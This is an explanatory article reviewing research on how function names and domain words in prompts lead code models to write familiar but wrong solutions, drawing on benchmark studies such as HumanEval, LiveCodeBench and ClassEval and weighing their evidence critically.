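# How names and domain words in a prompt lead code models to recall the wrong algorithm

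## What does it mean for a code model to recall a solution instead of working it out?

A code model is a language model that writes programs from a prompt, usually a short specification in English with some program text around it. Code models write a lot of correct software, but when a task resembles a well-known one, they sometimes write the solution to the well-known task even though the task in the prompt differs in a way that matters. The resemblance may be as slight as a function's name or a single noun in the description. A small invented Python prompt shows the pattern.

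```python
def median(values):
    """Return the item in the middle position of the list,
    keeping the order in which the items arrive.
    The list has an odd number of items.

    >>> median([9, 1, 5])
    1
    """
```

The correct program, `return values[len(values) // 2]`, returns the item at the middle position. But "median" is a term from statistics, and the usual way to compute a median is to sort the numbers first. A model that writes `return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]` has produced the standard program for "median", which returns 5 instead of 1 on the example list.

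Recall here means producing a learned solution because the prompt resembles the setting in which that solution usually occurs. The model draws on what it stored during training in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than searching a database as it writes.

### From prompt to program

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, symbols or runs of spaces. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, describe the loop that all such models share. The model takes the prompt together with everything it has written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt *p* and a program made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, the probability of the whole program is therefore a product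 of single steps:

P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*₁ | *p*) × P(*s*₂ | *p*, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₜ | *p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁)

Training sets these probabilities. In the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing documents. Later stages adjust the model using sample answers and ratings. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, learned from 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

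In the median prompt the outcome hangs on one early token. After `return`, the model gives some probability to `sorted` and some to `values`. The function name, the description and the worked example all bear on that choice at once, and nothing in the loop itself ranks the description above the name. Once `sorted` is on the page, every later token depends on it, and the loop has no step that deletes. (Models that reason step by step write working notes before the program, by the same procedure.)

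Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same program each time. This makes experiments repeatable, but the output doesn't show whether a token had 51 per cent of the probability or 99. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them.

A coding prompt can have up to four relevant parts. The signature is the line that names the function and its parameters. The description states the task in prose. Constraints limit the input, for example to a list of odd length, as above, or to numbers up to a maximum size. Examples pair an input with the correct output. Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions, classes and parameters, and they appear mostly in the signature. Domain nouns are words from a subject area, such as "currency"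 or "graph", and they appear mostly in the description.

### How researchers score the programs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with tests, and a test runs the program on some input and compares the output with the right one. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues define it as a case of a more general measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes. They draw *n* programs for each task, count the number *c* that pass, and average this quantity over the tasks:

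1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from a set of *a*. With *k* = 1 the expression simplifies to *c*/*n*, the fraction of programs that pass. Greedy decoding produces only one program per task, so each task scores 0 or 1.

Much of the evidence about names comes from three benchmarks. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced together with Codex, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its prompts, like the median example, contain a signature, a few lines of description and usually some examples. They have no separate section for constraints. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average description length of 231 characters. In a prompt this short, the function name is a large part of the information the model has about the task.

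With so few tests, a wrong program can pass. If every test for the median task used a list already in ascending order, the sorting program would pass them all. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) raises this objection to HumanEval and introduces HumanEval+, which has the same 164 tasks with several hundred tests for each.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three programming contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date each problem appeared. The paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with about 17 tests each, and the collection has grown since. These prompts are much fuller than HumanEval's. A typical one has a story in prose, numerical limits, the input and output format, and several worked examples with explanations, so a reader who misses something in one place can often find it in another.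 LeetCode problems also come with starter code, which the model is given too.

The tasks in ClassEval are larger. A Python class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that operate on it. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents 100 class tasks, written by hand in roughly 500 hours, with an average of 33.1 tests per task. Each prompt is a skeleton of the class that contains its name, a description, the code that sets up its data, and a signature, description and examples for each method. One skeleton, `VendingMachine`, has methods named `purchase_item` and `restock_item`, and a reader could guess most of the program from the names alone. Names in contest code are much shorter. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports a median variable name length of about eight characters in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems.

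Researchers sometimes use these collections to test how well a model reads code. Le and colleagues, for instance, give the model a finished program and ask it to summarize the program's purpose or predict its output on some input. A model may rely on names differently when it reads code than when it writes it.

### What can come back from training

The most literal form of recall is reproducing text from a training file character for character. Under the common definition, given by Ippolito and colleagues, a string is memorised if it occurs in the training data and some prompt makes the model produce it. This definition is strict. If a model reproduces a stored program but translates the variable names into French, the output no longer matches, even though the program does the same computation.

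A model can also recall the solution to one known problem, however the prompt words it. This requires exposure, meaning that the model saw the problem with its solution during training, perhaps many times. The program it writes may derive entirely from training files even if it shares no long run of characters with any of them.

The third possibility is a solution template, a general program pattern learned from many examples. It need not come from any particular file. One template is breadth-first search, which explores a network outward from a starting point, nearest places first. Another is the knapsack table, which records the best value obtainable for each capacity of a container and builds large cases out of small ones. "Sort, then take the middle" is a very small template. Human programmers have something similar. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich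 proposed that experts have "programming plans", generic fragments for stereotyped sequences of actions, and conventions for combining them.

Whether a template counts as memory depends partly on the definition. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, includes ideas and algorithms, as well as verbatim text, among the things a model can memorise. It describes memorisation roughly as learning that involves little generalisation, but acknowledges that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation. It also notes that people often want a model to have memorised the solutions to common problems. That seems right, since an engineer who recognises a shortest-route problem and writes breadth-first search has recalled a template, and nobody would ask them to reinvent the algorithm.

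We can say that a model works a solution out to the extent that its program changes when the requirements change and stays the same when only the wording does. The model can still use what it has learned. In the invented task, replacing "keeping the order in which the items arrive" with "after sorting" should change the program, but renaming the function `pick` should not.

The dates in LiveCodeBench help test some of these possibilities more than others. If a problem appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, the model cannot have seen that exact problem, and Jain and colleagues recommend scoring each model only on such problems. Which problems qualify depends on the model. A problem from early 2024 is new to a model with a 2023 cutoff but may have been in the training data of a model trained in 2025. Akli and colleagues, who use the latest 1,055 problems,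 call the benchmark contamination-free by design, but they do not state the range of dates or compare it with the cutoffs of their ten models.

Even a problem that is certainly new may have the same underlying solution as an older one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training item a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if the two share an algorithmic core but are worded differently, so that learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other. This happens when a contest writer puts a new story around a familiar method. Selecting problems by date also can't exclude templates such as breadth-first search, which was in the training data of every code model long before this year's contests. A model can apply it, rightly or wrongly, to a problem published this morning.

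### The failure, stated exactly

The failure occurs when the prompt contains a cue, the model writes a program that fits the cue's usual setting, and that program is wrong for the stated task. A cue is any part of the prompt that shifts which solution the model writes. If the invented task had really been about medians, the sorting program would still have been recalled, but it would have been correct, so it would not count as a failure. A cue can also move a model from a recursive program to one with an explicit stack. This changes the algorithm family, the class of programs that solve a task by the same method, but it is not a failure if both programs pass.

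Other errors, such as coding slips, can produce the same wrong output. Suppose the model had written `values[len(values) // 2 + 1]`, which uses the right method but is off by one position. On the list 9, 1, 5, this code returns 5, just as the sorting program does. Both fail the test in the same way, so someone has to read the code to tell the errors apart.

A prompt gives a clear case of this failure only if its other parts rule out the algorithm that the cue suggests. If the description had been only "Return the middle item of the list", with no example, sorting would have been a defensible reading, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the prompt. The clause about order and the worked example rule out that reading.

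A model may also fail simply because it lacks the skill. If it cannot handle list positions, it will fail this task whatever the function is called. To show that the name caused the failure, we need some evidence that the same model can do the same task without that name, which a single wrong program cannot provide.

Most of the experiments therefore compare two prompts, an original and an altered one. Consistent renaming gives an identifier one new name everywhere it occurs, without changing the task's meaning. In the invented prompt, `median` would become `pick` in both the signature and the example. Generalising a term replaces a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "currency" with "resource". A fail-to-pass flip occurs when the model fails with the original prompt and passes with the altered one, and a pass-to-fail flip is the reverse. Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording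 can produce fail-to-pass flips. A flip is weaker evidence than it seems, because any rewording changes all the probabilities slightly, and where two tokens were nearly tied, that can be enough to make greedy decoding switch to a different program.

Hartmann and colleagues note that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or had it stored. The same is true of a correct program, so recall is easiest to see when the recalled solution is wrong.

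### Why a model should attend to names at all

A good code model does not ignore names. *NatGen* (2022) describes source code as carrying information through two channels. The formal channel is what the computer executes, and the natural channel consists of the names and comments that people rely on to understand one another's programs. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) reports that identifiers make up almost 70 per cent of all characters in code.

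In most human code the name matches the behaviour, because programmers choose names so that colleagues can use a function without reading its body. Software engineers treat a mismatch as a defect. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) reviews tools that detect methods whose names do not fully describe what they do, since such names mislead developers and can lead to wrong calls and bugs. A model trained to predict code in which names usually match behaviour would do worse if it ignored them. After `def median(`, code that sorts is the most likely continuation, and when the description is thin, the name may be the only source of the missing details.

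The invented prompt is arguably unfair, since its author picked a bad name. A human colleague might question the name, and a study that puts false names in its prompts partly measures how a model resolves a contradiction. But a cue can mislead without being false. For example, a task may really be about currency and still need a different method from the one usually associated with that word.

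## Can a function name outweigh the instructions?

In an early code model, a function name could outweigh the instructions almost completely. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) reports what seems to be the first controlled test of a function name that conflicts with the description. The result is dated, since the version of Codex tested solved only 32.9 per cent of HumanEval. It shows that the failure can happen and how strong it can be, but not how often a current model would fail.

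### A sum named product_plus_2

Jones and Steinhardt took their hypothesis from psychology, where "attribute substitution" means answering an easier question in place of a hard one, as people sometimes do without noticing. A code model might do something similar if it worked from a function's name instead of its description.

The experiment began with three requests that Codex already fulfilled correctly, for functions that compute the sum, difference or product of their inputs. Each prompt then required a function name made of an operation and a number, such as `product_plus_2` for a function that returns a sum. The numbers were 0 to 5, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Combining the three descriptions, three operations and ten numbers gave 90 prompts, and Codex wrote one program for each using greedy decoding.

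If the instructions ask for the sum of `x` and `y` but name the function `product_plus_2`, the correct program returns `x + y`. A program that returns `x * y + 2` follows the name instead, and any other incorrect program counts as a different type of error.

| Where the name appears | Correct | Matches the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name requested | 100.0% | – | 0.0% |
| In the English request | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
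| In a signature below the description | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| In a signature above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

Codex scored 100 per cent in the first row because Jones and Steinhardt started from requests it could solve. A simple lack of skill therefore can't explain its errors. This choice also means that all 90 prompts are variations on three very easy tasks, so they are far from 90 independent trials.

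The recipe even produces three prompts with no conflict in them, such as `sum_plus_0` for a sum. Codex got four of the 90 right when the name was in the English request, and up to three of those may be prompts where the name and the description agree. (The percentages in the last row fit 87 prompts, which is the number left without these three.)

Moving the name changed the kind of error but barely affected accuracy. When the description came last, directly above the body Codex had to write, fewer programs matched the name, but no more were correct. Instead, more were classed as "other error", which the paper does not break down. This category would include a blend of the two instructions, such as `x + y + 2`.

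This is probably not recall in the strict sense, since a model is unlikely to have seen many examples of a function that multiplies two numbers and adds 10,000. Codex more likely put the program together from the words in the name, much as it would have from a description. The experiment therefore shows how much weight a name can have as an instruction, but not whether a name can make a model recall a familiar solution.

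### The more familiar order of operations

Another experiment in the same paper uses a familiar program but no misleading name. Jones and Steinhardt paired three operations on two inputs (sum, difference and product) with four operations on one input (square, cube, quadruple and square root). Each of the 12 pairs has two possible orders. For example, a function can square its inputs and then add them, giving *x*² + *y*², or add them and then square the sum, giving (*x* + *y*)². Programmers computing distances or variances usually square first, so Jones and Steinhardt expected that order to be more common on GitHub.

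Codex was right on six of the 12 prompts with the common order (50 per cent) and two of the 12 with the rare one (17 per cent). Where reversing the order led to an error, Codex wrote the program for the common order in three of four cases (75 per cent), though these counts are small.

This test is useful because the prompt contained no function name, so nothing in it contradicted the description. Codex still wrote code for a similar task that was presumably more common in its training data, instead of the one requested. In the name test, the function name conflicted with the description, and training frequency may have played no part. A model could have either weakness without the other.

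The separation isn't perfect. In the example printed in the paper, Codex had to square the sum of its inputs. It named the function `square_sum`, which fits the request, and then wrote a body that adds the squares. But `square_sum` could just as well describe a sum of squares, so a name may have contributed here too, even though the experimenters did not supply it.

Jones and Steinhardt also tried prompts that supplied the function name and put the description in a comment below it. Accuracy was 54.1 per cent, and 27.2 per cent of the errors put the common order in place of the rare one. No error went the other way. A frequency effect would produce this pattern, though the percentages suggest only about three such errors. Nobody counted the two kinds of program on GitHub, so it remains a conjecture that one order is more common there. For some pairs, the order makes no difference to the result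 (the square of a product equals the product of the squares), so a swap could produce a wrong answer in fewer than 12 pairs.

### Was Codex wrong to follow the name?

One can object that a contradictory name makes the request ambiguous, so there is no right answer. An undated online review of *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* similarly complains that the test measures how Codex handles a conflicting prompt and has little to do with answering a simpler question. That seems fair as a criticism of the psychological label, since `product_plus_2` isn't simpler than a sum.

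The objection that the request is ambiguous is weaker. In Python, a function's name doesn't affect what it computes, so a function named `product_plus_2` can return a sum. Such a program looks odd, but it satisfies every part of the request.

Accuracy can also collapse when the description contradicts itself. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 insert conflicting requirements into HumanEval tasks, then scored models against the original tests. GPT-4's Pass@1 fell from 73.8 to 6.7 per cent. This is close to Codex's score under a conflicting name, but it is hard to count the whole drop as failure, because a program that satisfies one requirement may have to violate the other. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), which uses similar tasks, describes them as forcing a choice between competing resolutions. A collapse in accuracy under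 conflict is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards names. The better evidence from the Codex experiment is that, when the name came after the description or inside it, at least 70 per cent of programs computed what the name describes.

Jones and Steinhardt suggest that programs across GitHub may match their signatures more often than their descriptions. If so, a model would predict code better by following the function name when it conflicts with the description, and training would reward something other than what the user wants. This is a plausible account of Codex, but they give no count to support it.

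Treating the name as the true specification also leaves many failures unexplained. Codex would then score 80, 70 and 51.7 per cent in the three positions, still far below its 100 per cent on the plain requests. Between 15.6 and 43.7 per cent of its programs satisfied neither instruction. Jones and Steinhardt similarly say that their tests expose errors whichever behaviour one counts as correct.

Text other than names also misled Codex. In a separate experiment, Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated, unfinished function, with a body such as `pass` or `return False`, before each HumanEval task. Codex repeated that line in 81 per cent of its programs on average. Some of the name effect may come from the same general weakness, a tendency to produce output that resembles nearby text in the prompt.

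### Taking the name away

A milder test removes the function name instead of replacing it with a misleading one. *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation* (Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski, 2023) divided each prompt into three "Blocks of Influence": the function name with its inputs, the description, and the examples. One block could then be altered while the others stayed in place.

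To hide the name, they replaced it with `func` everywhere, including in the examples. Other placeholders, such as `XYZ`, gave the same results. They deleted keywords from the description only when a word of similar meaning remained elsewhere in the prompt. They also deleted the examples from the third block. The tasks came from HumanEval and from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems for beginners.

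The experiments covered several sizes of five model families: CodeParrot, InCoder, CodeGen, Bloom and Codex. The scores below are Pass@1 percentages on HumanEval, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Original | Name hidden | Keywords deleted | Examples deleted | Name hidden and keywords deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (second version) | 49.4 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 24.2 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 26.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 11.5 |
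| Bloom, 176 billion parameters | 16.4 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| InCoder, 6 billion parameters | 15.2 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.5 |

Across the main models and both benchmarks, hiding the function name lowered scores by an average of 19 per cent relative to the originals. Deleting all the keywords lowered them by 22 per cent, and doing both lowered them by about 40 per cent. Mouselinos and colleagues conclude that models get most of their information from the description, and that a model relies on the name, and on similarly named programs from training, when it cannot understand the description well enough.

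Codex's scores fit the idea that the function name and the keywords can each partly stand in for the other. Codex lost 4.9 points without the name, 12.3 without the keywords, and 25.2 without both, which is more than the two separate losses combined. The other three models in the table don't show this pattern, perhaps because their scores were already low.

Mouselinos and colleagues read the drop in performance when the name is hidden as a sign of memorisation. It could equally come from losing useful information. In one of their examples the original name is `pairs_sum_to_zero`, and InCoder writes a correct double loop over pairs of numbers. With the name hidden and the examples deleted, the description still specifies two distinct elements that sum to zero, but InCoder writes a line that tries to sum each individual number as if it were a list. This looks more like a weak model missing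 a hint than one recalling a familiar solution to the wrong task.

Misleading names can sharply reduce a code model's accuracy even when removing the names does not. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave four models the signature and first lines of a HumanEval solution, without the description, and asked for the rest. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed 86.2 per cent of the tasks with the original names, 89.4 per cent with placeholders such as `var0`, and 57.5 per cent with names borrowed from an unrelated function.

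The other models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, lost at most about 6 per cent of their original score with placeholders and between 17 and 34 per cent with borrowed names. Both changes removed the true names, so the harm came mostly from what the false names suggested. But the prompts included no description, only a few lines of code, so the result doesn't show whether the same names would have outweighed a clear instruction in English.

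### What about newer models?

No one seems to have published a replication of the name-conflict test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025), which reversed key words in the descriptions of 50 LeetCode problems, for example from "max" to "min", but kept the old function name. It ran the programs on the tests for the original problem, so a pass usually meant that the model had solved the old task. The study compared the old name with a neutral one on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The median pass rate was 46 per cent with the old name and 34 per cent with the neutral one.

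On these figures, the name still matters, but the models give most of the old answers even without it. The size of its effect is uncertain because elsewhere the paper puts the gap on these reversed tasks at 3 to 6 points in one passage and 15 to 21 in another. The set-up also differs from the Codex test because most of the old description remained in the prompt. The surrounding text therefore supported the name, whereas `product_plus_2` had no such support.

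Much of the other recent work asks models to read code. Le and colleagues gave newer models finished programs with misleading names, such as a summing function named `compute_max`, and asked for the output. Pass@1 fell by 0.3 to 8.9 points across four models and two benchmarks. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading identifiers lead models to make more high-confidence errors. But a model reading finished code can check the name against the body. When a model writes a function, there is no body yet, and the name is part of the information it works from. The modest drops that Le and colleagues found may therefore understate the effect of misleading names on writing code.

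Newer models seem better at detecting conflicts. In 2025 Larbi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and six open models could tell clear task descriptions from flawed ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from −0.1 to 0.47. In *FCP* (2026), models summarising ten coding tasks with conflicting requirements identified the conflict in 25 of 30 summaries. Anthropic's Opus, when asked directly, identified it in 81 of 90 replies. A model could still identify a conflict between a name and a description and then write the sum anyway. Neither study tested that kind of conflict, although Jones and Steinhardt published their method and the 90 prompts are only a line or two long.

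## Does a model give the old answer when the task has been changed?

When Ismailov and Asanova reversed key words in LeetCode problems, many of the models' programs still passed the tests for the original version. Giving the old answer is more informative than an ordinary error. Suppose an exercise familiar to the model asks for the sum of a set of numbers, and an experimenter changes "sum" to "product". For 2, 3 and 4, the right output is now 24. A model that lacks the skill could make many different errors, such as leaving out the last number and printing 6. If it prints 9, it has added the numbers, and since the altered prompt no longer mentions a sum, the idea of adding them presumably came from training.

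The inference only works if the old and new tasks give different answers on the test input. The set 1, 2, 3 can't distinguish a sum from a product, because both are 6. The altered prompt also has to leave out the old task, or the model could have taken the old answer from it. Ismailov and Asanova left most of the old description in place, so their result doesn't show whether the model recalled the old answer or got it from the prompt.

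Even when a model clearly gives the old answer, that doesn't show what it recalled. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a similar test on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which some answers contradicted the altered puzzle. A model cannot have derived such an answer from the puzzle it was given. It may have memorised the published solution or fallen back on patterns from widely spoken languages, and the study does not separate these explanations. Likewise, a model that adds when asked to multiply may have memorised this exercise, or it may add because that is the most common thing programs do with a set of numbers.

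### A sum in place of a product

The example with the sum comes from *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues, 2022), an early study of Codex. The researchers gave Codex 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website where programmers practise and compete, and it solved 111 from the problem statement alone. They then picked 20 problems that were easy to alter and changed the task in each. Codex failed 17 of the 20. When they asked for the product of a set instead of its sum, it wrote the same summing program as before.

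Lack of skill is a poor explanation for that case, because Jones and Steinhardt began with plain requests for a product, which Codex fulfilled. But Karmakar and colleagues say only that Codex "often" returned the original solution and give no count. Their figure of 17 is for all failures, so the number of old answers could be much smaller.

Their better evidence that Codex had seen the problems before comes from 88 problems whose opening sentence did not say what to compute. Given only that sentence, Codex still produced a complete, correct solution to the original problem 33 times. One such sentence says only that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that computes the average mark, and it passed all of HackerRank's tests. Averaging is an obvious guess for marks, but the exact input format is much harder to guess.

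In another test, the prompt kept the task but left out the input and output formats. Codex matched the missing formats in 84 of 100 problems. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because problems on one site tend to share conventions, which a model could learn without storing any particular problem.

Codex did not always give the old answer when a familiar task was changed. Fizz Buzz is a well-known interview exercise in which a program checks numbers for divisibility by three and five, and Codex must have seen it many times. When Karmakar and colleagues varied the two divisors, Codex wrote correct programs for almost every combination. Some of its errors were unrelated to the usual version, such as reading "twenty-three" as a subtraction. The divisors are obviously parts of Fizz Buzz that can be changed, which may be why Codex handled new ones so easily.

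### Changing one step of the solution

Twenty hand-made variants are too few to compare models. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the making of variants and altered 1,518 tasks. An earlier version, *Memorize or Generalize?*, made variants by mutating the wording, paraphrasing it and rewriting the code. The current version relies on code rewriting and keeps paraphrasing as a control.

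In code rewriting, GPT-5 first changes one piece of logic in the reference program, such as "largest" to "smallest", without changing the inputs. It then edits the description to match, changing as few words as it can. In a second prompt, GPT-5 checks that the new description matches the new program, which must also pass its own tests. Four programmers also reviewed every pair of original and rewritten tasks. They judged the two versions similar in difficulty for 91 per cent of the tasks from MBPP+, a better-tested edition of the beginners' collection MBPP, and for 79 per cent of those from the harder BigCodeBench. The remaining variants were split about evenly between easier and harder.

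The score, which Zhang and colleagues call the Harmful Memorization Index, is a product of two quantities:

index = *S* × max(0, 1 − *A*ₙₑᵥᵥ / *A*ₒₗ𝒹)

*A*ₒₗ𝒹 and *A*ₙₑᵥᵥ are the model's Pass@1 on the original and altered tasks, so the second factor is the relative drop in accuracy. *S* is the average similarity between the programs the model writes for the altered tasks and the reference solutions to the *original* tasks. It averages two measures, how much the programs' syntax trees overlap and how few edits turn one program's text into the other's. A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest. Qwen-2.5 7B, for instance, fell from 38.0 to 19.7 per cent on BigCodeBench, a relative drop of 0.48. Its similarity was about 0.27, so its index was 0.13.

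| Model | MBPP+ original | Relative drop | Index | BigCodeBench original | Relative drop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57.7% | 21.1% | 0.060 | 22.8% | 58.1% | 0.144 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.5% | 8.5% | 0.024 | 38.0% | 48.3% | 0.130 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 75.1% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 44.0% | 38.7% | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 1.3% | 0.002 | 30.8% | 44.4% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 41.8% | 36.8% | 0.088 |
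| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 3.1% | 0.008 | 48.6% | 39.5% | 0.093 |

The larger models adapted almost perfectly on the easy tasks, but every model in the table lost more than a third of its score on BigCodeBench. The Qwen versions trained for code had a slightly higher average index on BigCodeBench than the general versions (0.137 against 0.114), mostly because their programs looked more like the reference solutions.

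New wording alone is unlikely to explain the drops. When GPT-5 reworded the original descriptions without changing the tasks, the Qwen models' scores did not fall at all on MBPP+, and fell by a relative 5.4 per cent on BigCodeBench, against 45.9 per cent for the altered tasks. This control has a gap, though. The reworded tasks kept their old tests, while the altered BigCodeBench tasks needed newly built ones. If some of the new tests are stricter or faulty, part of that large drop has nothing to do with the models. On MBPP+, where Zhang and colleagues reused the old test inputs and only recomputed the outputs, the drops are much smaller. (The tasks are also easier, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.)

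The similarity half of the index is more troubling. Code rewriting changes one step, so the correct program for the new task also looks much like the old solution. In one BigCodeBench pair, the two reference programs differ only in whether they call `nlargest` or `nsmallest`, so a model gets nearly the same similarity score whichever it writes. A model also gets a high score if it adapts correctly but fails because of an unrelated slip. Running the failed programs on the original task's tests, as Ismailov and Asanova did, would be a more direct check.

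The paper prints ten tasks that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved in the original form and failed in the altered one. It gives both reference solutions for each task, but not the program the model wrote. One task originally asked for the *n*th decagonal number, 4*n*² − 3*n*, and its altered version asks for the *n*th dodecagonal number, 5*n*² − 4*n*. For *n* = 3 the answers are 27 and 33. If the model's program for the altered task returned 27, that would be good evidence of recall, whereas 30 would suggest that the model hadn't learned the rarer formula.

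Zhang and colleagues state that a high value of their index describes behaviour and does not show that a task was in the training data. Their training experiment supports this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on reference solutions from four fifths of BigCodeBench, and its index rose from 0.072 to 0.182 on the remaining fifth, which this training did not include. They suggest that the model relied more on learned patterns or adapted less well. But most of the rise came from the index's similarity factor, which more than doubled from 0.19 to 0.41, while the relative drop rose only from 37 to 44 per cent. This points to a change in style. A model trained on a thousand or so reference solutions will start to write like them, which raises the index even if the model recalls nothing about the task. When training instead rewarded programs for passing tests, the index rose only to 0.080.

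Learned habits can carry over to a new task even when the model has no stored answer to repeat. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports a test outside programming that gave nine recent models problems written like riddles but with plain, literal answers. The models looked for a trick in 49.7 per cent of these trials, compared with 82.7 per cent for genuine riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that there was no trick, but every other model looked for one in more than a third of trials. Since the problems were new, the riddle form itself seems to have led the models to look for a trick, much as a familiar-looking programming task may lead a model to use a solution template.

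### Old outputs for new inputs

An old answer is easier to recognise when it is a single value, such as the output of a program. Le and colleagues had models predict the output of finished programs. They kept only programs with many branches, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 solutions from LiveCodeBench, and ran each one five times.

They renamed the identifiers in four ways. Placeholders such as `var1` and `method1` preserve the role of each name but remove its meaning. Ambiguous names are long strings of similar-looking characters. Cross-domain names come from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` from medicine. Misleading names suggest the wrong behaviour. The table gives Pass@1 as a percentage.

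| Model | Original | Placeholders | Ambiguous | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
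| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Removing names from LiveCodeBench programs lowered GPT-4o's output prediction scores by up to 14 points, which is odd because names in contest code are short and carry little meaning. Removing them made little difference when the models summarised the same kind of program. GPT-4o's summaries went from 73.4 to 70.1 on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the judge. On ClassEval, where names carry more of the meaning, its summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Le and colleagues suspected that the original LiveCodeBench names had been helping the models remember published outputs.

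To test whether models give the old answer when the task has changed, Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs, whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. They discarded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, where a match could easily be luck. They counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with ambiguous names and twice with misleading ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, in the same order, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. There were hardly any cases on ClassEval. Le and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve stored pairs of code and output.

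For GPT-4o, the difference between original and misleading names is probably real. If the names made no difference and the cases were independent, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. A split as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about 10 per cent of the time, and Llama's 9 to 3 about 15 per cent, so those comparisons are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of cases left after filtering, so we can't calculate how often a model repeats an old output.

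A model can also give the old output by accident. Contest programs often return small whole numbers, so if the published output is 3 and the new one is 4, a model that counts one too few will give the old answer. Discarding true-or-false programs doesn't remove this problem. But GPT-4o was almost as accurate with misleading names on the published inputs, so it should miscount about as often with them. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 13 to 2, which is the best evidence in the paper that names help models recall stored outputs.

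The same evidence explains the drops in accuracy much less well. If the drops came from losing access to memory, accuracy should fall most under the names that suppress old outputs most. For GPT-4o, misleading names suppressed old outputs most, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. It fell by 14.2 points with ambiguous names, which left more old outputs in place. Llama shows the same reversal, losing 4.7 points with misleading names and 23.8 with ambiguous ones. DeepSeek V3 gave no old outputs on LiveCodeBench under any names and still lost 7.5 points when the names were ambiguous.

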